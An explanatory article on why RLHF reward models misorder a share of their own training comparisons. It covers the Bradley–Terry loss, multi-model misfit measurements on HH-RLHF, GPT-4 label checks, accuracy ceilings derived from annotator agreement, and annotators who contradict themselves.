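# Why reward models fail to fit their own training preferences

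## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, meant to track how much people would prefer that response. AI companies use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that uses people's judgements to steer a language model when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), developers first train the reward model on the choices of many crowdworkers, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

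In the second step, the reward model stands in for the annotators, so it matters how well it has learned their choices. After training, it still ranks many of its training pairs in the wrong order, about a quarter of them in one widely used dataset.

### Collecting comparisons

The training data consist of comparisons, each containing a prompt, a response that an annotator chose and a response that the annotator rejected. Anthropic's early data took the simplest form. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a procedure in which crowdworkers saw a prompt and two responses from a model, and marked the more helpful one or, in a separate set of comparisons, the more harmless one.

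OpenAI asked for rankings instead when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfit after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together.

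Annotators often record how strong their preference is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce these answers to a binary label before training, so marginal and strong preferences get the same label. The developers of the language model Command A instead trained on graded labels, with 0.5 for a tie and 0.999 for the most trusted data (*Command A*, 2025). Lambert also points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so both responses may be wrong.

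Some labels do not come from people. One training set in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, has 270,000 comparisons labelled by the language model GPT-4o, and another has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets.

### From a language model to a score

Most reward models start out as language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each position it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the last layer and attach a linear one with a single output, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state, plus a constant:

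score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state at the final token of the response, so it can depend on the whole text. The standard method, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Training adjusts w and usually some or all of the parameters of the underlying language model.

Once trained, the reward model can score new responses without an annotator. Ouyang and colleagues fed the scores to a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Command A's developers also used their reward model to evaluate models and filter data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without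 a separate reward model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Annotators supply choices and the model supplies scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which, as *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes, is also the basis of Elo ratings. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If each strength is the exponential of a score, the formula simplifies to:

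P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(score gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of −2 gives 0.12.

The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change any probability. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the fit either. The training objective therefore gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

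Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all comparisons. For one comparison the loss is:

loss = −log σ(score gap)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 2.13 at a gap of −2. It approaches zero as the gap widens but never reaches it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that covers the same loss, interprets minimising it as moving the predicted probabilities towards the rates at which annotators chose each response. The loss therefore measures how well the probabilities match those rates and does not directly count how many comparisons are in the right order.

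### What one update does

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of comparisons, works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each parameter (the gradient), and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. A single comparison contributes:

change in parameters = learning rate × σ(−score gap) × gradient of the score gap

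The last factor points in the direction that widens the gap fastest. The middle factor is a weight that depends on how well the model already fits the comparison. A comparison missed by 2 points has a weight of 0.88, and one fitted by 2 points has a weight of 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on errors, but the weight cannot exceed 1 however large the error is, and it never reaches 0 for comparisons the model already fits. Eight comparisons fitted by 2 points can together outweigh one missed by 2 points, if their gradients are all the same size as its gradient and point the opposite way.

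The gradients are often different sizes, however. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the push on the scoring layer equals the weight multiplied by the distance between the two responses' hidden states. If the model has missed a comparison by 2 points and the hidden states are 1 unit apart, the push is 0.88. A comparison already fitted by 2 points, with hidden states 10 units apart, gets a larger push of 1.2. In the original RewardBench test set, the reasoning comparisons had the smallest distances on average and received the weakest updates. Many of them pair a correct solution with one that looks almost the same but contains a mistake. Rescaling the loss to offset distance improved performance in that category by more than 5% in some settings.

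All comparisons also share the same parameters, so a step that fits one of them changes the scores in the others. To a first approximation, the effect on a second comparison depends on how closely the two gradients align. The gap between the second comparison's preferred and rejected scores widens if the gradients point the same way and shrinks if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a reward model can score responses only by their length, and its training data is four comparisons between a long response and a short one, all with the same difference in length. Annotators chose the long response in three of them. The model has one number to adjust, the score per unit of length, and training settles it where the pulls from the four comparisons balance. At that point, the three comparisons each have a gap of 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) and pull with weight 0.25, while the fourth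 has a gap of −1.1 and pulls the other way with weight 0.75. The model still scores the rejected response higher in the fourth comparison, but more training would change nothing because the loss is already as low as this model can make it. A real reward model has millions or billions of numbers to adjust, though, and could in principle find another feature that distinguishes the fourth comparison.

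### Missed comparisons and accuracy

A missed comparison is a training comparison whose score gap is negative after training. A model's misfit is the share of training comparisons it misses, and its training accuracy is the share it orders correctly. The two add up to 100%, leaving aside exact ties.

Held-out accuracy is how often a reward model correctly orders the responses in comparisons that developers kept out of training. It depends on which comparisons they hold out. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the contractors left out and 72.4% for those whose choices were in the training data.

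Training accuracy also has to be measured after training ends. During the first pass, the model scores each comparison before being updated on it, so the accuracy logged at that stage is closer to held-out accuracy.

An invented example with three comparisons shows that accuracy and loss don't always improve together. In comparison A, the annotator chose a correct sum over a wrong one; in B, a clear summary over a muddled one; and in C, a short, blunt reply over a longer, more polite one. Each cell in the table gives the score gap, with the loss in brackets.

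| | A | B | C | Mean loss | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, partway through training | 2.0 (0.13) | 0.5 (0.47) | −1.0 (1.31) | 0.638 | 2 of 3 |
| Model 1, after more training | 4.0 (0.02) | 3.0 (0.05) | −1.2 (1.46) | 0.510 | 2 of 3 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 (0.64) | 0.1 (0.64) | 0.1 (0.64) | 0.644 | 3 of 3 |

With more training, Model 1's mean loss falls by a fifth, but its accuracy does not change. Its scores for C move further from the right order, and the gains on A and B outweigh this in the mean. Model 2 orders all three comparisons correctly, though by small margins, and has the highest mean loss in the table. A developer who looked only at the loss would pick Model 1 both before and after the extra training.

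### Why the misses are a puzzle

Small models have to make compromises of this kind. Large networks seem not to, because they can memorise, meaning they can get a training example right only because it was in the training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn. Standard image classifiers still reached between 99.3% and 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network matched 95.2% of the random labels. It still matched about 90% with regularisation, meaning parts of training that deliberately limit how closely a model fits its data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026)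 still treats this result as a central puzzle about how networks generalise.

Storage capacity does not seem to be an obstacle either. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and a comparison's label carries at most one bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave a lower estimate for random labels, about 0.8 bits per parameter. Even at that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store 800 million labels, and the larger of the two RewardBench 2 training sets has only 270,000. This is a rough extrapolation from much smaller networks, but the margin is a factor of almost 3,000.

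Reward models show signs of memorising their training data when they are trained on it repeatedly. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models for three epochs (full passes through the data) and continued five of the runs to ten epochs. The loss dropped sharply after each epoch, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised every comparison.

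Reward models trained in the usual way still fail to reproduce many of the preferences in their training data. The possible causes are annotators who contradict themselves or one another, context missing from the data, cyclic preferences, which no single score can represent, limited model capacity, and training that developers deliberately limit.

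## How many training comparisons reward models miss

The measured share of training comparisons that a reward model gets wrong depends on when the comparisons are scored and whether one model or several score them. Published accuracy figures come from three different counts, which are easy to confuse.

### Three ways of counting

Accuracy logged during the first epoch is held-out accuracy, because the model scores each comparison before training on it. The average over the epoch is usually a little lower than the finished model's held-out accuracy, because it includes the early steps, when the model had learned very little.

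Developers often train reward models for only one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its Bradley–Terry reward models for one epoch on the grounds that they overfit beyond it, and *Command A* reports that performance collapsed in a second epoch. If the log of such a run ends at 70% accuracy, the developer knows roughly how accurate the model is on new comparisons, but not how many of its training comparisons it still gets wrong.

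Measuring misfit requires scoring the whole training set again after the last update. From the second epoch on, the accuracy logged during training gets closer to this re-scored accuracy, because the model has already trained on every comparison at least once. It still lags behind, because a slightly earlier version of the model scored each batch.

Researchers can also train several models on the same data, average their score gaps for each comparison, and count the comparison as missed if the average is negative. The share of comparisons missed this way may differ from the share any one model misses. If three models give a comparison gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and −1.3, the average is −0.2, so the comparison counts as missed even though two of the models order it correctly. If the gaps are −0.1, −0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.2, so the comparison counts as fitted even though two of the models miss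 it.

### Ten models trained on the same data

The figure of about a quarter is an early averaged count, from January 2024. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. They held out 10% for validation and trained ten reward models on the remaining 153,000 or so, shuffling the order each time. All their experiments started from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

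For each training comparison, the team calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten score gaps. The mean was negative for about 25% of comparisons, or roughly 38,000, even though every model had trained on all of them. Many other means were only slightly above zero. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, repeats the measurement on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, where the mean was negative for about 15%.

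The table shows three of the team's examples from HH-RLHF.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Remarks that this is a tough question | Gives a paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running the user likes | Asks what kind of programme the user wants | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
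| The home address of a singer | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

In the first example, a mean gap of −5.86 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 0.3% for the annotator's actual choice. The second is close to a tie.

The number of epochs matters because repeated passes over the data give a model more chance to memorise it. The appendix to the January version gives one epoch for all methods but doesn't mention the ten models separately. According to the later version, the team sometimes trained reward models for two or three epochs to observe overfitting, but always used the model from the end of the first epoch for reinforcement learning. The ten models were therefore most likely trained for one epoch, though neither version confirms this.

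If that is right, the team measured misfit just before training and validation accuracy diverged. In their training curves, the two rose almost together during the first epoch. Training accuracy then kept rising, while validation accuracy leveled off and fell slightly. For the standard method, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps, shortly before the end of the first epoch (about 4,800 steps at their batch size of 32). With more epochs, the 25% would probably have shrunk.

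### Why the misses are not accidents of one run

A single model's misses could be partly due to luck. For example, a comparison seen early in training may have lost its influence by the end, and a different order would have produced different misses. Averaging over ten models is a way to test this explanation.

If each of the ten models missed a random quarter of the data, independently of the others, and all gaps were the same size, the average gap would be negative only when at least six models missed the same comparison. That would happen for about 2% of comparisons, but the average was actually negative for 25%. Independent misses could produce that figure only if each model missed nearly 45% of its training data, which is barely better than guessing. The calculation is rough because real gaps vary in size, but the difference is too large to be due to chance, so most of the misses must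 be common to most of the models.

The standard deviations can show whether all ten models agreed on a comparison. No number in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean (when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by ten, as the team did). In the study-advice example, no model's gap can therefore be higher than −5.86 + 3 × 0.75 = −3.61, so all ten missed it. By the same reasoning, all ten ordered the home-address example correctly. They must have disagreed about the running example, because ten positive gaps with a mean of 0.0027 could not have a standard deviation as large as 0.22.

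Wang and colleagues concluded that the models agree on most comparisons but that consensus is difficult on a minority. They did not report how many comparisons all ten models missed. The 25% therefore includes both comparisons that every model gets wrong and comparisons whose average is so close to zero that an eleventh model might have changed its sign.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training comparisons by mean gap, divided them into 20 equal groups and averaged the standard deviations within each group. The averages were steady across the middle groups and rose towards both ends. They took this as a sign that models have trouble agreeing on very strong preferences and on serious labelling errors.

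However, models can differ widely in the size of the gap and still put the responses in the same order. The home-address example has the largest standard deviation in the table and the running example has the smallest, but the models order the responses differently only in the running example. Differences in scale alone could produce the U shape. If one model's scores are all multiplied by 1.1, a gap of −5.86 changes by 0.59 and a gap of 0.0027 hardly changes.

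The misses these models share don't rule out most of the possible causes. All ten models were trained on the same labels with the same method, probably from the same starting model, and the team reports varying only the order of the data. A problem with the labels, Llama 2 or the length of training would therefore have affected all ten alike. A better test would compare models of different families and sizes, trained for different lengths of time, to see which misses remained.

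### The check against GPT-4

When ten models contradict a label, either the models or the label could be wrong. As an outside check, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to pick the better response in each comparison in the validation set, about 17,000 comparisons that the ten models had not trained on. They sorted the comparisons by average gap and divided them into groups of 500.

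GPT-4 agreed with the original label in 95.6% of comparisons in the group with the highest average gaps. In the group nearest zero, it agreed in 54.4%, slightly above chance. In the group with the lowest gaps, it agreed in 16.4%, and in the other 418 of 500 comparisons it agreed with the reward models rather than the annotators.

This is good evidence that average gaps carry information about the labels. If the models' strongest disagreements with annotators were arbitrary, we would not expect GPT-4 to share them. The team concluded that language models have some ability to recognise noise in their training data, then tested the effect of flipping or softening the suspect labels.

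The rate of 0.164 can't be applied to every missed comparison, though, because the lowest group contains only the 3% or so of the validation set whose labels the models contradicted most strongly. Many of the misses have gaps much closer to zero, where GPT-4 had no clear preference for either side. GPT-4 also judged only comparisons that were new to the models. Comparisons that are still missed after training on their labels may be different, and the team did not report checking any of those.

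GPT-4's judgments may be skewed too, because GPT-4 and the reward models are all built on language models and may share biases that the original annotators lacked, such as favoring fuller answers. The team did instruct GPT-4 to ignore length, and they reported that it agreed with their human evaluators 91% of the time, close to the 93% agreement among the evaluators themselves.

GPT-4 was also instructed to choose the response that was both more helpful and more harmless, whereas Anthropic's annotators had judged one quality at a time. GPT-4 could therefore reject a useful but risky answer that an annotator, asked only about helpfulness, had correctly chosen.

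### Accuracy figures from 2025

Several papers from 2025 report related figures, but none of them repeats the ten-model measurement. The closest is by Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, who followed individual HH-RLHF comparisons through several epochs of training. For each comparison they recorded the average loss, how much the loss varied, and how often the model had the order right:

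accuracy of a comparison = epochs in which its score gap was positive / total epochs

The measure averages over one model's training epochs instead of over several models. A comparison missed in the first of two epochs and fitted in the second scores 0.5, so the measure can separate comparisons that a model learns late from those it never learns. Most comparisons had a low average loss, but a second group had high loss and low accuracy.

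For later experiments, the team defined the "non-robust" comparisons as the half of the dataset with the highest average loss. They fixed that cut-off in advance, so the size of the group can't be used to estimate how many comparisons reward models fail to fit.

A reward model's error rate on held-out comparisons gives a rough upper limit on its misfit, because a model rarely does worse on comparisons it has trained on than on new ones of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues found a held-out accuracy of 68.05% on HH-RLHF for a standard reward model with 3 billion parameters, an error rate of about 32%. The 25% misfit from the ten-model measurement is not far below this limit. The comparison is loose, since the two teams used different models and averaging over ten models tends to reduce errors, but it suggests that training on a comparison once makes only a modest difference to whether the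 model orders it correctly.

The limit is much lower for some other kinds of data. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average held-out accuracy was 75.2% on UltraFeedback, a general dataset labeled by GPT-4, and 97.1% on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics comparisons.

In the same paper, reward models built from four small language models correctly ordered every training comparison in an artificial dataset, as well as every comparison with a new prompt. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that all expressed agreement and four rejected responses that all expressed disagreement. This shows that reward models with the usual design and the Bradley–Terry loss can fit every training comparison when one simple rule explains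 all the labels. It does not show whether they can learn exceptions to a rule, because the dataset had none.

| Study | Data | What the researchers counted | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Training comparisons, average of ten models | about 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Training comparisons, average of ten models | about 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Held-out comparisons | 32.0% |
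| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Held-out comparisons | 27.4% |
| *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* | UltraFeedback | Held-out comparisons | 24.8% |
| *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* | RewardMATH | Held-out comparisons | 2.9% |
| *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* | Agreement and disagreement | Training comparisons, scored after training | 0% |

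The ten-model measurement cannot show whether reward models mainly miss the comparisons that annotators found close. Wang and colleagues call the average score gap "preference strength", but the gap is the models' estimate. The labels in the study record only which response the annotator chose, so an annotator may have felt strongly about a comparison with a negative gap.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*. They used quality scores from outside the training process to divide UltraFeedback into three parts. The first contained the third of prompts whose four responses differed most in quality. The other two contained the remaining prompts, split into those with mostly good responses and those with mostly poor ones. They then trained language models on each part with SimPO, a variant of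 DPO, and tracked how often the models favoured the chosen response.

Accuracy was high from the start for pairs of responses that differed most. For pairs of similar, good responses, it began low and rose steadily, while for pairs of similar, poor responses, it improved only a little. This fits the idea that models struggle most with close comparisons. But Lee and colleagues measured accuracy during training, and on language models they were training directly, so their curves don't show how many training comparisons a finished reward model gets wrong.

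## Inconsistent annotators and the accuracy they allow

Some of a reward model's errors on its training preferences can come from the labels alone. When annotators give different answers to the same comparison, no set of scores can fit all their choices, so even a model that has learned their preferences perfectly will fail to match some of them.

### How split labels produce misses

Suppose a training set contains ten nearly identical comparisons. In each, someone asked for a pancake recipe and an annotator compared a short answer with a long one. Seven annotators chose the short answer and three chose the long one. A model that cannot tell the ten comparisons apart has to put the same difference in score, z, between the short answer and the long one every time. Its total loss is:

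total loss = −7 log σ(z) − 3 log σ(−z)

The loss is lowest where σ(z) = 0.7, which means z = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The model then predicts that 70% of annotators will prefer the short answer, which is the same share as in the labels. But in the three comparisons where the annotator chose the long answer, the model scores the chosen answer 0.85 below the rejected one, so it gets those comparisons wrong. Its misfit is 30%, even though no other value of z would give a lower loss.

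No other value of z would reduce the number of misses, because any positive value misses the same three comparisons and any negative value misses the other seven. Raising z to 3 would increase the mean loss from 0.61 to 0.95, because the model would assign 95% probability to a choice on which annotators split 7 to 3.

Reward models can come close to matching the rates at which people choose. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind HH-RLHF, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response at each score difference. The rates closely followed the logistic function for a model trained only on helpfulness, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. Even a model with accurate probabilities will be wrong about a quarter of the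 time when it gives one response a 75% chance of being chosen.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true preferences and used them to label 300,000 pairs of responses. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. A model that reproduced the true scores exactly would therefore get about 100,000 of the noisy labels wrong, even though those labels followed the Bradley–Terry model.

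The 33.6% depends on the scale of the scores, so it is not an estimate for human annotators. Doubling every score would keep the responses in the same order but flip fewer labels. All the responses also came from one 4-billion-parameter language model, so many pairs were probably close in quality.

### From the agreement rate to an accuracy ceiling

The accuracy ceiling is the highest expected accuracy any predictor can achieve on fresh labels, given how annotators split on each comparison. Most datasets have only one label per comparison, so developers can't see the splits. But they often know the agreement rate A, which is how often two annotators give the same label to the same comparison, and they can use it to calculate bounds on the ceiling.

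For a single comparison, let p be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response, and let d = 2p − 1 be its margin. The margin is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. The best a predictor can do is pick the popular response, which is right with probability p, or (1 + d) / 2. Two annotators drawn independently agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one. The probability of that is p² + (1 − p)², which simplifies to (1 + d²) / 2. Averaging over all comparisons gives:

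ceiling = (1 + mean of d) / 2

A = (1 + mean of d²) / 2

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling cannot be lower than A. And since the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, the mean of d is at most √(2A − 1). Therefore:

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The table applies this to two well-known agreement rates.

| Agreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Fresh labels that even the best predictor misses |
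|---|---|---|---|
| 72.6% (InstructGPT) | 72.6% | 83.6% | 16.4% to 27.4% |
| 63% (HH-RLHF) | 63% | 75.5% | 24.5% to 37% |

The ceiling is lowest when annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. An agreement rate of 72.6% would then mean that they were unanimous on 45.2% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The ceiling is highest when annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison, which at the same agreement rate would be 83.6% to 16.4%.

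A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, because both annotators' labels are noisy, while a model can pick the more popular response every time. In the pancake example, two annotators agree only 58% of the time, but a model that always picks the short answer is right 70% of the time. The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% accuracy on the contractors whose labels they were trained on, almost the same as the contractors' 72.6% agreement with one another. The models had not necessarily reached their limit, because the ceiling could be up to 11 percentage points higher.

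### Where the ceiling falls in practice

Some researchers assume the upper end. *TripScore* (2025), which develops a reward for travel planning, converts an agreement rate of 71.7% into a ceiling of 83.9% using a three-option version of the upper formula, which assumes every item is equally noisy. To check this assumption, the paper predicts how often three annotators would all agree, and the prediction is close to the observed 59.0%. With only two options, this check could not test that assumption, because three annotators would all agree at a rate of (3A − 1) / 2 however the splits vary between comparisons. Learning anything about that variation would take at least four labels per comparison.

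In datasets with many labels per comparison, the split between annotators varies a great deal from one comparison to the next. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from one dataset of summaries. In one, 22 annotators split 11 to 11, and in the other all 22 chose the same summary. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 labels for each pair of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and also found a wide range of splits.

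*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the dataset of summaries, reports that annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 72% and 83.2%. When the team took the majority vote of three annotators, agreement with the researchers' own choices rose from 72% to 77%. If annotators had been either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison, voting would not have helped, because it would not change the unanimous choices and the evenly split ones would still be decided by chance. If they had split in the same proportion every time, agreement would have risen to about 78%. The ceiling is therefore probably closer to 83% than to 72%. This inference is rough because it treats the researchers and the annotators as one population, and the team could only test comparisons that several annotators had labelled.

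With enough votes, researchers can also estimate the ceiling directly. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, has five votes per pair. On average, 74.1% of the votes were on the majority side, and the paper uses this as a ceiling. But five votes are too few for this method, because chance alone nearly always gives a small panel a majority. If all five designers had chosen by coin toss, the average would still have been 68.75%.

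*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. One group's labels determine the best prediction, and the other's test it. The resulting ceiling applies only to the population the annotators came from and to the information the model receives.

### Where the two agreement rates come from

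The formula assumes that annotators answer independently and are drawn at random from the population whose choices the model has to predict. Neither rate in the table fully meets these conditions.

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 percentage points. OpenAI had selected them with a screening test. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), one criterion was whether their labels matched the researchers' own. The ceiling that their agreement rate sets on accuracy therefore applies to a selected group, not to the public. Screening doesn't seem to have made the group unusually like-minded, though, because a second group of unscreened contractors agreed with each other more often (77.3%).

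The contractors may not have answered independently either, since they could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Two people who have discussed a comparison will agree on it more often than the formula assumes, which makes the ceiling look too high. In the summary project, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Shared instructions alone don't cause this problem, because they affect the labels the model has to predict in the same way.

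The contractors ranked up to nine responses at once, so misjudging a single response could make as many as eight comparisons wrong. This doesn't raise or lower the agreement rate, but the comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

The 63% figure from Bai and colleagues has a more serious problem because it measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers, and the two groups' judgments can differ considerably. In an earlier OpenAI project described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers choosing among four options agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with hired annotators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

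With two populations, only the lower limit still holds. The crowdworkers' ceiling can't be below 63%, because nobody could agree with them that often if they were more evenly split. But it could be as high as 100% if the crowdworkers all agreed with each other on every comparison and the researchers disagreed with them on 37%. So we can't tell from the 63% how much of the 25% misfit on HH-RLHF is due to split labels, which could account for all of it or none.

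The sample also had only about 320 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of around 5 percentage points. Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unrepresentative, because their reward models did several percent worse on it than on the full test set. They had also left out every comparison where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, so the dataset contains fewer close comparisons than crowdworkers faced.

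More recent agreement rates have similar limitations. *TaP* (2025) reports that three annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. All three were PhD students with research interests in computer science, a much narrower group than chatbot users.

### Beating the ceiling by memorising

The ceiling applies only to fresh labels, because training labels are fixed and a large enough model can memorize them. In the pancake example, if each of the three prompts where the annotator chose the long answer happened to contain a typo, a model could use the typos to give all ten comparisons a positive score gap. Its mean loss could then fall almost to zero, below the 0.61 it would reach by matching the 7-to-3 split.

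Memorisation of this kind reduces accuracy on fresh labels. If new annotators judged the same ten comparisons and split 7 to 3 again, the model that had memorised the old labels would match only 58% of the new ones, while a model that always favoured the short answer would match 70%. More generally, a model that has memorised every label will have an accuracy of exactly A on fresh labels for the same comparisons, because each stored label is one annotator's answer.

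Accuracy above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign. Under a fixed rule in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, if a classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, researchers must conclude that test labels leaked into training, that the estimated ceiling was too low or that the two measurements used different procedures, not that the classifier is superhuman.

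A reward model has seen the labels in its training data and can memorise some of them, and the misfit figures show a faint sign of this. The average scores from Wang and colleagues' ten models matched the labels on about 85% of the training comparisons between Reddit summaries. The OpenAI annotators' agreement rate of 72%, on summaries of the same kind, implies an accuracy limit of at most 83.2%. Some memorisation would explain the difference, but so would a small error in the agreement rate, since a rate of 74.5% would raise that limit to 85%.

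Split labels alone therefore don't explain why a network with room to memorise the exceptions fails to do so.

### People who contradict themselves

Two annotators may disagree because they have lasting differences in preference, or because one of them gave an answer that he or she wouldn't repeat. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the same person twice.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets with scoring scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored responses from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The team used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs with similar meanings that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences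 in each dataset.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates are surprisingly far apart. In the paper's appendix, 54.9% of the 43,933 similar pairs at the same threshold were inconsistent, so the median probably comes from this larger set.

A person may have good reason to give different scores when two prompts are similar but not identical. In PRISM, people also scored responses, while the team matched pairs by their prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the larger set, the rate of inconsistency stayed between 54% and 55% whether the prompts were loosely similar or exactly the same. That would make sense if the scores differed mainly because the responses did.

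The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It is based on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the team itself judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a difference of 15 points could be correct. The other three pairs, which made the same request in different words, are a fairer test. In those pairs, 29.2% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. But the average scores for the two reactor prompts were also 15 points apart, so annotators as a group seem to have seen a real difference between them.

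The clearest evidence is 44 cases in which a person scored exactly the same response to the same prompt from the same model at least twice. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The team selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so we can't calculate how often annotators are inconsistent without knowing how many repeated scores were consistent.

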